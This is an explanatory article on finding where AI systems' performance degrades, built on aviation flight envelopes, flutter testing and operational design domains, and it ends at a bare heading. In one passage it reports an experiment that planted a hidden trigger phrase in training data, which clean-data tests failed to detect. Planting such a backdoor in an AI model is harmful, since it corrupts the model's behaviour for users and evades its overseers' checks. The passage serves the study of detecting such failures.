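# Performance envelopes of AI systems and how to find where behaviour begins to deteriorate

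## Where does the idea of a performance envelope come from?

A performance envelope is the set of conditions under which a system does its job to a stated standard. The phrase comes from aviation, where engineers draw an aircraft's limits as a closed line on a chart and pilots fly within those limits.

Makers and users of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar question about their systems. For example, a program that pulls the totals out of invoices may do well on clean two-page scans and badly on a crumpled forty-page one. Somewhere in between, its error rate passes the level its users can accept. That point is the edge of the program's envelope, also known as the degradation boundary. Makers and users need to find it before someone relies on the program beyond it.

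Aircraft testers solved much of this problem for aircraft decades ago. Some of their methods also apply to AI, but others depend on facts about air and metal that have no obvious counterpart in software.

### The flight envelope

On a chart with airspeed along the bottom and altitude up the side, the region in which an aircraft can hold level flight looks roughly like an upside-down U. The left side is the stall speed, below which the wings no longer carry the aircraft's weight. It rises with altitude because thin air gives less lift. The top is the height beyond which the aircraft cannot climb, and the right side is the speed at which drag equals the engines' maximum thrust.

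A pilot can leave this region for a while, for instance by diving. Pulling out of a dive strains the structure far more than level flight does, so engineers draw another chart, the V-n diagram, which plots airspeed against load factor. Load factor is the lift on the wings divided by the aircraft's weight. It is 1 in level flight and 2 in a turn tight enough that everyone on board feels twice as heavy. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires an airliner to be strong enough at every combination of airspeed and load factor on or inside the diagram's boundary. Under the rules printed with the FAA's *Design airspeeds* (2012), designers must allow for a load factor of at least 2.5 in any airliner that weighs more than 50,000 pounds at take-off, and somewhat more in lighter ones.

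The right-hand side of the diagram is the design dive speed, which the FAA requires designers to place well above cruising speed. They can keep cruising speed at or below 80 percent of dive speed, or they can calculate how much speed the aircraft would gain if something upset it and it flew for 20 seconds on a path 7.5 degrees below its original one before the pilot pulled up. If they use the calculation, the gap must also be wide enough for gusts, instrument errors and small differences between airframes. A margin is a distance of this kind, kept between the conditions in which people may use a system and the place where they think its edge lies.

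All of this is designed capability, which before the first flight rests on calculation and on wind-tunnel and ground tests. During a test programme, pilots and engineers often use "flight envelope" more narrowly, to mean the part of the designed envelope that flights have already covered. This part, called the demonstrated envelope, is very small at the start of the programme.

NASA's test flights of the X-59 show how a team enlarges a performance envelope. The agency is flying the experimental jet to learn whether supersonic flight is possible without the loud boom. The designers intended the aircraft to fly at Mach 1.4 (1.4 times the speed of sound, about 925 mph) at 55,000 feet. On its first flight, in October 2025, it flew at 230 mph and 12,000 feet. For the second flight, the team planned to repeat a condition from the first and then try 260 mph at 20,000 feet, according to NASA (2026).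 The test pilot, Jim Less, described the method as raising speed and altitude "in small, measured chunks". NASA reported that the aircraft had reached 43,000 feet and about Mach 0.95 by 14 April 2026. It announced that the aircraft reached Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet on 12 June, a few days after its first supersonic flight at Mach 1.1.

Cathy Bahm, who manages the project, told NASA that the team's priority was to get high and fast as soon as possible, so that engineers could examine the riskier part of the envelope. The pilots then filled in the lower and slower part while the engineers studied their findings. Test plans more often prescribe a build-up, with low airspeed before high and small control movements before large ones. Flight Test Safety Fact, a newsletter for the profession, warns that such rules look sufficient but can each have pitfalls. A build-up orders tests by perceived risk,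 so it depends on the testers judging correctly where the risk lies.

### Flutter testing

Not every edge of the envelope is dangerous. An engine at maximum thrust prevents the pilot from going faster, but a pilot can fly past the speed at which flutter begins. Flutter is an oscillation in which the air, the springiness of the structure and its inertia reinforce one another, and it often ends in structural failure. *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995) traces the first recorded case to a British bomber in 1916 and notes that home-built aircraft have fluttered at as little as 55 mph.

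Below the flutter speed, vibrations die out. If something knocks a wing and sets it swinging with amplitude $A$, the amplitude after $t$ seconds is roughly

$$A\,e^{-\zeta\omega t}$$

where $\omega$ is the frequency of the vibration and $\zeta$ is the damping ratio. With $\zeta$ above zero the swing fades, and with $\zeta$ below zero it grows. An aircraft has several natural patterns of vibration, or modes, such as the wings bending up and down or twisting, and each has its own damping. Flutter begins at the speed at which the damping of at least one mode falls to zero. That gives engineers a number they can measure at a safe speed and follow towards the edge.

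Early crews had no such number, so they flew to maximum speed and watched what happened. In 1935 the German engineer von Schlippe tried a more careful method. He shook the aircraft in flight with a rotating unbalanced weight, at one speed after another, and plotted the size of the response, which climbs steeply as flutter approaches. German testers used the technique successfully on several aircraft until 1938, when a Junkers JU90 fluttered and crashed. According to Kehoe, the probable causes were weak shaking and poor measuring and recording equipment.

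The modern procedure refines von Schlippe's. The pilot holds the aircraft steady at a test point, then either the pilot or an onboard device sets the structure vibrating. X-59 pilots have a manoeuvre for this, according to NASA. Engineers on the ground estimate the damping of each mode from the structure's response, add the values to a plot of damping against speed, and extend the trend to the next test point. If the trend still looks safe there, the pilot accelerates. The work is slow, and clearing the basic F-14 fighter took 489 sweeps of an onboard shaker through its range of frequencies.

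Kehoe describes two tests in which the damping trend worked as intended. On a KC-135 tanker with winglets added, two modes at about 2.6 and 3.0 cycles per second began to couple as speed rose. Their damping fell gradually, and the team stopped the test when it was no longer safe to continue. On an F-16 with a particular load of missiles, bombs and fuel tanks, the oscillation that began at zero damping stayed limited in size, so the pilot could fly to the speed where damping reached zero and engineers could compare that speed with their forecast. A straight line through the earlier measurements had predicted it closely.

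Forecasts rarely get a check of that sort, because test flights seldom come near the flutter speed. Lind (2003), in *Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter Prediction Methods*, reports an experiment that ran until the structure broke. NASA engineers built a fibreglass wing 18 inches in span and weighing 2.66 pounds, mounted it under an F-15, and flew it to ever higher speeds over four flights and 21 test points. It fluttered and broke up at about 460 knots. Lind then asked what each of five prediction methods would have forecast along the way. The most common one fits a curve to the damping measured so far,

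$$\zeta(V) = a + bV + cV^2$$

and takes the speed $V$ at which the curve reaches zero as the flutter speed.

The damping showed no trend towards instability until the wing reached about 350 knots, three quarters of the speed at which it was destroyed. Forecasts from the slower flights were scattered, and some gave no usable speed because the fitted curve never crossed zero at a real, positive value. In a separate analysis of the tests at Mach 0.65, one statistical method predicted flutter at 2,867 feet per second, compared with a reference value of 749. Above 350 knots, all the methods that relied only on measurements converged on the correct flutter speed. The early forecasts were unreliable partly because the data were poor. The shaker often failed to excite the relevant mode, and only 15 of the 21 test points yielded a damping value.

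The fifth method combined the measurements with a physical model of the wing. It gave a reasonable, slightly cautious forecast almost from the start but did not improve after that. Lind suggests relying on the model at low speed and on the measurements near the edge. This result is discouraging for anyone hoping to copy the technique elsewhere, because a warning quantity can stay flat for most of the approach. Over that stretch, the testers' usable forecast came from knowledge of the mechanism.

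Kehoe is wary of the method too. Damping can follow a curve that a simple extrapolation misses, and an aircraft can pass from stable to unstable within a few knots. A weak test can also miss an edge that is already there. In one 1950s programme, a pilot kicked the rudder to make the tail vibrate and no flutter followed, but small rockets then set off flutter at a speed 5 knots lower. The structure was already past its edge during the rudder test, but the kicks were too weak to show it.

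Regulators address these doubts partly by requiring a safety margin. The FAA's *Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2024) calls for manufacturers to show that an airliner is free of flutter at speeds up to 15 percent beyond its design dive envelope. Test pilots fly only up to the demonstrated dive speed, so beyond it engineers rely on calculations, which they check against wind tunnel models and ground vibration tests. In flight tests, they should try to identify a clear trend in damping as speed increases. If none appears, the FAA expects enough extra test points to give confidence that there is no adverse trend.

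Grauer, Reich and colleagues (2023) describe how the X-56A, a NASA research aircraft, was deliberately flown beyond its flutter speed while an active control system suppressed the oscillation. Ordinary testing doesn't need to cross this edge. Engineers can estimate where it is and stop short, because damping usually changes smoothly as the aircraft approaches the edge and they know that it is zero there.

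### Operational design domains

The performance of a self-driving car may depend on the type of road, the weather, the light, the traffic, the speed and the region. These are too many conditions to plot on two axes, and some are categories with no natural scale. The automotive industry therefore describes an automated vehicle's limits in words and ranges, as an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which the maker says the system is designed to operate. A maker might restrict a feature to motorways, in daylight, below a certain speed. Some vehicles check parts of the domain themselves and, for example, switch off automated lane changes in heavy traffic.

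An operational design domain describes the conditions in which a car's maker intends it to drive, which may differ from those it can handle. The car may misread lane markings under low winter sun on a road well inside its declared domain, and it may drive well on roads that its maker left out. The performance envelope is the set of conditions in which the car actually drives well enough. As with an aircraft, the demonstrated envelope is the part of that set for which tests have provided evidence.

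### Systems that learn from examples

The systems that steer such cars, like those that answer questions or read invoices, are mostly learned from examples rather than written out as rules. Developers choose a very flexible mathematical function, collect examples, and train the function by running a procedure that adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. The trained system's behaviour depends on the examples at least as much as on what its developers intended.

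A trained model returns an answer for any input in the right format. A classifier with only two labels, cat and dog, will give one of them to a photograph of a bus, and a language model will continue a contract in a language that was rare in its training data. An aircraft near a limit often shakes or stops climbing, but a model's answer may show no sign that the input is unlike the training data, and may even come with a high confidence score.

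Distribution shift is a difference between the examples developers used to train a system and the inputs people later give it. The system's accuracy on inputs like its training examples may then be a poor guide to its accuracy on the new inputs.

Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) combine the two traditions in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* by putting a learned component inside a flight envelope. Their hypothetical component works during take-off, and its specification covers speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above. There is too little take-off data for altitudes below sea level, so they restrict the learned model to zero feet and above, and the surrounding software must handle anything lower. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so if the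 specification was meant to include them, it was wrong, and the error would show up only in operation.

Both gaps lie along axes the engineers had already chosen. Kaakai and colleagues also define a category that is harder to detect, which they call "novelty". It covers data that falls inside the domain on every listed parameter but would fall outside if the list included one more. A monitor that checks only speed and altitude will let such a case through, and an engineer looking at the chart would see a point in the middle of the permitted region.

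Flutter engineers can usually list the conditions that matter, though covering them all is a lot of work. Besides speed and altitude, the FAA asks them to consider fuel and payload, ice, autopilot modes, engine settings and a range of failures. Requests to a language model vary in length, language, subject, phrasing and an unknown number of other ways, and whoever tests the model has to guess which of them matter. The tester also can't count on the model's behaviour changing smoothly. Changing a single word can turn a right answer into a wrong one, whereas an aircraft's damping at 300 knots is usually a fair guide to its damping at 305.

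The biggest difference may be that AI testing has nothing like damping. Flutter engineers know from the equations of motion which quantity to watch and what value it takes at the edge of the envelope. AI testers have candidate warning signs, but no similarly strong theory for judging which one to trust or how far from the edge it will start to change.

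## What exactly is the envelope of a learned system?

A learned system rarely has a definite failure point like a wing's stall speed. Its error rate rises as conditions worsen, so a definition of its envelope has to start from that rate.

An operating condition, $c$, is one combination of the circumstances in which people use the system, such as a 200-page document with a poor scan. The condition space, $C$, contains all the conditions under consideration. Let $p(c)$ be the probability that the system behaves acceptably in condition $c$, and let $t$ be the lowest probability its users will accept. The performance envelope is then

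$$E_t = \{c \in C : p(c) \ge t\}$$

and its edge is the set of conditions where $p(c) = t$. Mathematicians call this a level set. A contour line on a map is another example, since it joins all the points at one height. If performance drops abruptly, say from 97 percent to 80, there may be no condition exactly at $t$, and the edge is simply the border between the conditions that pass and those that fail.

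Someone still has to choose the axes that describe a condition, the measure of acceptable behaviour, the threshold, and the cases to average together when estimating $p(c)$. Changing any of these can move the envelope's edge even if the system stays the same.

### A system that reads contracts

Suppose a company uses an AI system to extract dates, fees and notice periods from contracts. Its engineers test it on contracts of three lengths, with good and poor scans, and record how often it reads a contract acceptably. The table gives invented pass rates, with each cell's share of the company's contracts in brackets.

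| | 10 pages | 50 pages | 200 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good scan | 99% (50%) | 97% (20%) | 91% (5%) |
| Poor scan | 96% (15%) | 90% (7%) | 70% (3%) |

With a threshold of 95 percent, three of the six cells are inside the envelope: good scans of 10 and 50 pages, and poor scans of 10 pages. The other three cells hold 15 percent of the company's contracts. The average over all contracts is still 96.25 percent, because most contracts are short and well scanned. A manager who looked only at the average would approve the system for all contracts, and it would misread three in ten of the long, badly scanned ones.

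The envelope includes five cells when the threshold is 90 percent, but only one when it is 98 percent. The measure matters as much as the threshold. Suppose each contract contains ten items and the system gets each item right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others. It scores 99 percent if the engineers count items, but about 90 percent if they count contracts with all ten items right.

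Now suppose the engineers never recorded scan quality. They would see only the two rows combined, a 95.2 percent pass rate for all 50-page contracts, and would put the poor scans inside the envelope even though those pass only 90 percent of the time. The combined rate also depends on the share of poor scans, which is 26 percent of the 50-page contracts. If that share rose to 29 percent, the rate would fall below 95 percent and the 50-page contracts would leave the envelope, even though the system read each kind of contract as well as before.

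### Two difficulties at once

Engineers often save time by varying one axis and holding the others at an easy setting. Starting from a clean 10-page contract, they would find that the pass rate falls by 8 percentage points at 200 pages and by 3 with a poor scan. If they added the two losses, they would expect a pass rate of 88 percent for long, badly scanned contracts. The actual rate is 70 percent, a loss of 29 points instead of 11.

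Statisticians call the discrepancy an interaction. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), which concerns language models that write programs, defines it as the actual result minus the result that the separate effects predict. For the contract reader that is

$$70 - (99 - 8 - 3) = -18$$

and the negative sign means that the two difficulties do more harm together than their separate effects would suggest. Measuring interactions takes many more tests. The experiment in *Compound Prompt Constraints* has three factors with three settings each, which makes 27 combinations.

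The size of an interaction depends partly on the scale used to measure it. In the contract example, length multiplies the odds of failure by about 9.8 and a poor scan multiplies them by about 4.1. Applying both multipliers to the clean 10-page contract gives a predicted pass rate of 71 percent, which almost exactly matches the observed rate. An engineer who worked in odds would therefore see hardly any interaction. But the engineers can't tell from tests along single axes which scale is right, so they still have to test some combinations.

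Difficulties don't always compound. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, trained simple classifiers to predict which Telegram and Reddit posts would attract most attention. They reduced the amount of training data and corrupted some of the labels, separately and together, then fitted

$$\text{error} = e_0 + a\sigma + b\rho + c\,\sigma\rho$$

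where $\sigma$ is the shortage of data, $\rho$ is the share of wrong labels, and $c$ (a number here, not a condition) is the interaction. A positive $c$ would mean that the two problems compound. They estimated it at −0.03 on both sets of posts and at +0.03 on a set of breast cancer records, and in no case was there significant evidence of compounding. The result covers a single pair of stresses on small models, so it is weak evidence about long documents and language models. It does make the contract example look like one possibility among several, and not the rule.

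### Thresholds and margins

The six cells locate the contract reader's edge only roughly, between 50 and 200 pages for good scans and between 10 and 50 for poor ones. If performance falls in a straight line between the tested lengths, the edge is at about 100 pages for good scans and 17 for poor ones. A cautious company might accept good scans of up to 80 pages and poor scans of up to 10, leaving margins of 20 and 7 pages. These margins have to cover errors in the test results and the possibility that performance doesn't fall in a straight line.

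A threshold of 95 percent is arbitrary unless it follows from what happens when the system fails. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, shows how to derive one for a system that warns pilots when an aircraft on the ground is approaching a No Entry sign. A neural network looks for the sign in 12 successive camera images, and ordinary software confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of them. The safety analysis allows the system to miss a sign at most twice in 10,000 taxi operations. If the network misses the sign in any one image with probability $q$, independently of the other images, the chance of at least 7 misses is

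$$\sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, q^i (1-q)^{12-i}$$

This stays within the allowance as long as $q$ is no more than about 0.124. The network can miss about one image in eight because a few misses do no harm.

Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. At that rate the formula gives a failure chance of about 0.00005, a quarter of the allowance. The margin also determines how much testing the engineers must do. If they want the measured miss rate to be within $\epsilon$ of the true one, with at most a probability $\delta$ of a larger error, a standard bound requires

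$$\eta \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

independent samples. Pai takes $\epsilon$ as half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and $\delta$ as one in a thousand, which comes to 26,393 images. Halving $\epsilon$ would quadruple the number.

The weak point is the assumption that misses in successive images are independent. A trained network that no longer learns gives the same output every time it receives the same image, so its failure probability comes entirely from variation in the images it receives. Successive images of one sign are much alike, so if low sun hides the sign in one, it will probably hide it in the next eleven too. In the extreme case, a network could miss one sign in ten in every image and never miss the others. Its miss rate per image would still be 0.1, but the system would fail to confirm one sign in ten, 500 times the allowance. Pai accepts the assumption for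 setting the requirement but not for checking compliance, which engineers must do with realistic sequences of images.

### When an axis is missing

The miss rate per image leaves out low sun, and the engineers' chart for the contract reader could also leave out a condition that matters. Suppose the system always reads one cleanly scanned, 50-page contract correctly and always misreads another of the same length and scan quality, perhaps because someone has amended the second by hand. Both contracts are at the same point on the chart. If the two kinds of contract are equally common there, $p(c)$ is 50 percent, which describes neither kind. Adding an axis for handwriting would split the point into two conditions, one where the system always succeeds and one where it always fails.

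Failures confined to a rare kind of input are harder to notice. The pass rate of 97 percent for clean 50-page contracts could mean that the system has a 3 percent chance of misreading any of them, or that 3 percent of them contain handwritten amendments and the system misreads every one. Engineers can distinguish these possibilities by running each contract several times. If the same contracts keep failing, something about those contracts is responsible, although the engineers still have to work out what. Until they do, the chart will show contracts with handwritten amendments as comfortably inside the envelope when they are far outside it.

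Researchers have proposed several definitions of an AI system's limits, and they deal with this problem in different ways.

### Domains that designers write down

An operational design domain records what the designers intend. The standard definition, quoted in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), includes no pass rate. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes extending operational design domains from vehicles to AI systems in general, arguing that most assessments examine a system's general properties without considering its operational envelope.

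For the contract reader, such a domain might be typed English contracts of up to 80 pages with clean scans. Whether it includes typed contracts with handwritten amendments depends on a convention that *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) describes. A restrictive definition excludes anything the designers haven't listed, while a permissive one includes everything they haven't excluded. The restrictive definition is safer only if a person or a program checks incoming contracts for handwriting. Read literally, it also excludes logos, coffee stains and other harmless things that nobody thought to list.

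Kaakai and colleagues treat the flight envelope as the domain of the whole aircraft. It contains the domain of a component that combines a learned model with ordinary software, and the model itself usually has a smaller domain within that. In their take-off example, the model's domain excludes airports below sea level.

A domain can also exclude combinations of values that are each within range. A speed of zero and an altitude of 15,000 feet are each within range for take-off, but the combination is impossible because no runway is that high. The contract reader's domain also excludes a combination, but for a different reason. A rule that allowed contracts of up to 80 pages and separately allowed poor scans would admit 80-page poor scans, which are well beyond the edge.

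The handwritten amendment is a case of what Kaakai and colleagues call "novelty". In their example, the designers have left air temperature out of the parameters. At Mach 0.3 and 14,000 feet, in warmer air than the training data covered, the model gives a response that would suit Mach 0.225 at the same height. Software may be unable to detect such a case during flight, since engineers who knew how to detect it would have included temperature as a parameter. Occasionally the model's output is so far out of range that a simple check will stop it. Otherwise, Kaakai and colleagues rely mainly on a more thorough search for parameters during development.

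### Misbehaviour and hazards

Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, start from individual inputs. They compare a system's validity domain, the set of inputs it ought to handle, with the region where it misbehaves. For a program that recognises digits, the validity domain includes a handwritten 5 that people can still read but not an illegible scribble. The border of the region of correct behaviour consists of frontier pairs, each containing two similar inputs, one that the system handles correctly and one that it doesn't. The system passes if all the pairs lie outside the validity domain. Any misbehaviour on an input inside the domain counts as a deficiency, however rare that input may be in practice.

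This approach suits the missing-axis problem quite well. A typed contract and a copy with one handwritten change would make a good frontier pair, and anyone who compared them could see what had gone wrong. But the approach only works if the testers can vary the relevant feature. In tests of a self-driving car, Riccio and Tonella's search tool, DeepJanus, varied the shape of the road while the weather remained clear, so fog could never appear in a frontier pair.

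A component's error may do no harm. A car's vision system might mistake an animal for a pedestrian, and the car would stop anyway. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (Sharifi, Shin and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to argue that the boundary that matters for safety is that of the whole system in its surroundings. Each point in the paper's condition space combines a driving scenario with a sequence of outputs from the learned component. A point is unsafe if the car then breaks a safety requirement, such as keeping 1.5 metres from the vehicle in front.

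The simulator they use moves pedestrians at random, and small differences in input can produce very different behaviour, so safe and unsafe points are mixed together. They therefore define an unsafe region as one in which the proportion of unsafe points exceeds a threshold, $p_{th}$. To judge whether a point $x$ is near the boundary, they run simulations at points within a distance $\delta$ of it and calculate

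$$\hat p_{x,\delta} = \frac{\text{unsafe points found}}{\text{points tried}}$$

Their search method, MLCSHE, looks for places where this estimate is close to $p_{th}$. With $p_{th}$ at 5 percent, the boundary corresponds to $t = 95$ percent in the contract example. The distance $\delta$ determines which cases they average together. A frontier pair may lie far from this boundary, because a single failure can occur among neighbours that are nearly all safe.

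If a hidden factor makes half the runs at a given point unsafe, the estimated failure rate there is about 50 percent, and the region counts as unsafe whatever the cause. This precaution is reasonable, but it may keep the car out of many situations it could handle. If a hidden factor caused failure in only 3 percent of runs, the estimate would stay below the threshold and the region would not count as unsafe.

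Testers of language models also have to decide what counts as the system. An agent, a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks, depends heavily on the software around it. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) argues that public rankings should state whether they compare models inside the same software or complete systems, and should report robustness only for the conditions tested. The contract reader might have a larger envelope with software that rejects impossible dates than it has as a bare model.

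### Predictable systems

Zhou, Casares and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable artificial intelligence*, argue that people can make good use of an imperfect system if they can predict its "valid operating range", the conditions in which it will work. They illustrate this with six imaginary self-driving cars that each perform validly 62.5 percent of the time on average. One car's failures depend on how winding the road is, another's on fog, and those of two more on both. No simple formula based on bends and fog predicts the failures of the remaining two.

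Their formal version, the validity envelope, is the largest part of a system's use in which the average rate of valid results is at least $\omega$ and a predictor can forecast the results with an average error of at most $\sigma$. With $\omega$ at 95 percent, all six cells of the contract table could qualify, since their average is 96.25 percent. Suppose the predictor uses each cell's pass rate as its forecast. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure), would be about 0.033. Unless $\sigma$ is lower than that, the envelope includes the cell where the system misreads 30 percent of contracts.

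That may be acceptable to a company that cares only about its total number of errors, but it is a poor guide for the employee with a 200-page contract and a bad scan. Zhou and colleagues also describe a rule that accepts a case only if that case's forecast reaches a chosen threshold. With accurate forecasts and a threshold of 95 percent, this rule leaves the same three cells as the definition at the start of this section.

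The limit on forecasting error can help reveal a missing axis. If half the contracts at one point always pass and the other half always fail, a predictor that can't tell them apart does best by forecasting 50 percent for each, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. A score that high should prompt engineers to look for another axis, although random outcomes would produce the same score. If only 3 percent of the contracts always fail, the score is about 0.03, which is low enough to escape notice.

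### The competence envelope

Shakhovska and colleagues add a requirement about the reasons for a system's answers. Their competence envelope contains the conditions $\omega$ (here a point in the condition space, not Zhou and colleagues' threshold) that satisfy

$$R(\omega) \ge r_0 \quad \text{and} \quad F(\omega) \ge f_0$$

where $R$ is the reliability of the predictions and $F$ is the faithfulness of the explanations that accompany them. An explanation in this sense is an account of how much each part of the input contributed to the answer. They require it because, as they prove, two models can be identical on every test of their predictions and still behave differently once conditions change.

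The four axes are the drift of incoming data away from the original data, the shortage of training data, deliberate or accidental contamination, and the loss of computing resources. Starting from ordinary conditions, let $t_R(u)$ be how far the stress can increase in direction $u$ before reliability falls below its limit, and let $t_F(u)$ be the same distance for explanations. The edge in that direction is at

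$$\min\big(t_R(u),\, t_F(u)\big)$$

so whichever guarantee fails first sets it. If both guarantees can only get worse as stress increases, the envelope is star-shaped, which means that a straight line outward from ordinary conditions leaves it once and never re-enters.

Shakhovska and colleagues measured such an envelope for a classifier that predicts which messages from 11 Telegram channels reporting on war will be heavily forwarded. The classifier can return more than one label when it is unsure. Coverage, the share of messages whose returned labels include the right one, must be at least 0.88. The classifier's explanations, summarised as a profile of which text fragments it relies on, must also differ by no more than 0.20 from a reference profile.

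With 2,400 training messages, coverage fell from 0.93 in January to 0.82 by May as the news changed. The amount of training data hardly affected coverage, but it did affect the explanations. Their distance from the reference rose from 0.13 with 4,000 training messages to 0.33 with 300, and the passage of time made little difference. Coverage therefore set the envelope's limit on drift, and the explanations set its limit on how small the training set could be. With only 300 messages, coverage was still 0.91, so the classifier was outside the envelope only because of its explanations. Users who care only about correct predictions might reasonably consider the requirement on explanations too strict.

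The star shape depends on more stress never improving performance, and Shakhovska and colleagues accept that pockets of good performance beyond the edge would refute their hypothesis of a single, regular boundary. The contract reader, for example, might fail on 120-page leases but do well on 150-page loan agreements that follow a standard form. This pocket might disappear if the engineers added contract type as an axis.

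The envelope that Shakhovska and colleagues define can miss a failure caused by something that isn't one of its axes. In one experiment, they planted a rare verbal cue in some of the Telegram training messages, so that the classifier learned to treat it as a sign of popularity. Coverage remained at its 0.90 target, but when they added the cue to other messages, the classifier wrongly rated 88 percent of them as popular, compared with 28 percent before the planting. The explanation distance rose from 0.10 to 0.18, which was still within the limit of 0.20. They also planted a trigger phrase in the training data of a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and neither coverage nor explanations revealed it in tests on clean messages. The language model's explanations were at or beyond the 0.20 limit however much training data it had, so by the Telegram classifier's standard it would have had almost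 no envelope.

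## When does a decline count as deterioration, and is it gradual or sudden?

Performance usually starts to fall before the system reaches the edge of its envelope. The onset of deterioration is the first point along an axis at which performance is measurably below its baseline, the level the system reaches in easy conditions. Engineers who spot the onset have plenty of warning if performance then declines slowly, but if it collapses, the onset and the edge may be almost the same point.

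### Criteria for onset

The contract reader passed 99 percent of good scans at 10 pages, 97 percent at 50 and 91 percent at 200, so it reached its edge, the 95 percent threshold, at about 100 pages. An engineer who counts a fall of 3 percentage points as deterioration would put the onset at 75 pages, while one who waits for the 95 percent threshold would put it at about 100. The decline is nearly steady, so the curve has hardly any bend that could mark the onset.

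Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Hamiltonian-Inspired Local-Operator Ansatz for Slimming Large Language Models*, used a fixed drop in accuracy to decide how far they could simplify two language models. They replaced a growing number of each model's processing blocks with compact versions, retrained the new parts, and looked for the largest number of replacements that kept accuracy within 3 points of the original. They also required accuracy to stay more than 3 points below the original at every later step they tested, so that a single unlucky result would not be mistaken for the boundary.

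If deterioration is defined as a fixed drop in performance, the point where it begins depends on the baseline, and performance is not always best in the condition that looks easiest. *LEAPS* (2026), a test of language models on long inputs, includes tasks in which the model has to learn a pattern from examples. Strong models at first did better as inputs grew, because longer inputs contain more examples, and only later did worse. A tester who measured the drop from the shortest input would report a later onset than one who measured from the peak.

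An absolute threshold needs no baseline. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, a proposal from the AI security company Irregular, suggests plotting success rate against task difficulty and finding the difficulty at which the curve crosses a preset level, such as 10 percent. A threshold that low makes sense for dangerous abilities, since an attacker who succeeds one time in ten may still do a lot of damage. But an absolute threshold marks the edge of an envelope, so a decline from 99 percent to 96 goes undetected when the threshold is 95.

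Change-point methods look for the place where the curve bends. A simple version fits a flat line followed by a falling one,

$$p(x) = a - b\,\max(0,\; x-\tau)$$

and takes $\tau$, the point where the two lines meet, as the onset. Testers then don't have to agree on a size of drop. However, the procedure returns a value of $\tau$ even if the decline is steady from the start, so they should check that the bent line fits clearly better than a straight one.

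A steady average can also hide deterioration. Suppose a model answers 90 percent of questions about short documents correctly, wherever the relevant sentence is. In longer documents, it scores 95 percent when the sentence is near the beginning or end and 80 percent when it is in the middle. If a third of the questions depend on the middle, the average is still 90 percent. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports similar unevenness in three models, which made the least use of evidence near the middle of a text.

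Testers can catch such cases by tracking the worst group or the spread between groups. The variance of individual pass-or-fail results won't help, because it equals $p(1-p)$ and can't change while the average $p$ stays the same.

### The cost of detecting a small drop

All these criteria rely on measured pass rates, which vary by chance. To tell a pass rate of $p_1$ from one of $p_2$, a tester needs roughly

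$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent trials at each condition. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent when the rates are really equal, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference when it exists. Telling 95 percent from 92 takes about 1,060 trials at each condition. Telling 95 from 94 takes more than 8,000. With only 100 trials at each, the tester could reliably detect nothing smaller than a fall from 95 percent to about 83.

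The onset a team reports therefore depends on how many trials it runs. With 1,000 trials at each length, engineers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the contract reader's decline from its 10-page baseline by about 45 pages. With 100 trials, their chance would still be slightly below 80 percent at 200 pages. A report of "no significant decline" means little unless it also gives the size of decline the test was likely to detect.

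Testing the same items in both conditions reduces the number of tests needed. Suppose 4 percent of contracts pass as good scans and fail as poor ones, while 1 percent do the reverse. The pass rate again falls by 3 points, but testing about 430 contracts twice each is enough to detect the drop. This works for scan quality because anyone can make a bad copy of a good scan. It is harder for length because a 10-page contract padded to 200 pages is not much like a real 200-page contract.

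Testing many conditions makes false alarms more likely. An engineer who compares seven longer lengths with the baseline, each at the 5 percent level, has up to a 30 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Lu and colleagues' rule that later results must also stay below the limit partly protects against this.

### Scores that turn slopes into cliffs

The choice of score affects the shape of a decline as well as its onset. If accuracy on each part of an answer is $q$ and errors are independent, an answer with $k$ parts is completely right with probability $q^k$, as with the contracts of ten items. For 20 parts, that probability changes with $q$ as follows.

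| Accuracy on each part | Answers with all 20 parts right |
|---|---|
| 99% | 82% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 90% | 12% |

The same decline lowers one score by 9 points and the other by 70. The second score falls less if errors tend to cluster in the same answers.

*What Survives When You Compress a Recursive Reasoner for the Edge?* (2026) describes a small network that solves puzzles by repeatedly revising its answer. The researchers removed parts of it so that it would run on modest hardware. With a quarter of its structure gone, the network still filled in 86.4 percent of maze cells correctly, but it solved no maze completely. Its training had rewarded each cell separately, so it could produce plausible cells that didn't form a solution together.

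Such a cliff is partly a product of the scoring, but it may be what matters to the user, who can't use a maze route with a gap in it. An engineer trying to understand why the system is failing would learn more from the scores for individual cells.

The strict score is also reasonably good for detecting onset. When accuracy on each part falls from 99 percent to 98, the share of perfect answers falls from 82 percent to 67, and about 130 answers at each condition would be enough to detect the change. Scoring the parts individually would take almost as many answers, about 116 (2,300 parts). The strict score is much less useful when accuracy is already lower. If accuracy on each part falls from 85 percent to 75, the share of perfect answers falls from 4 percent to 0.3, and a tester might see two scores near zero and conclude that nothing had changed.

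### Compressed prompts and answers

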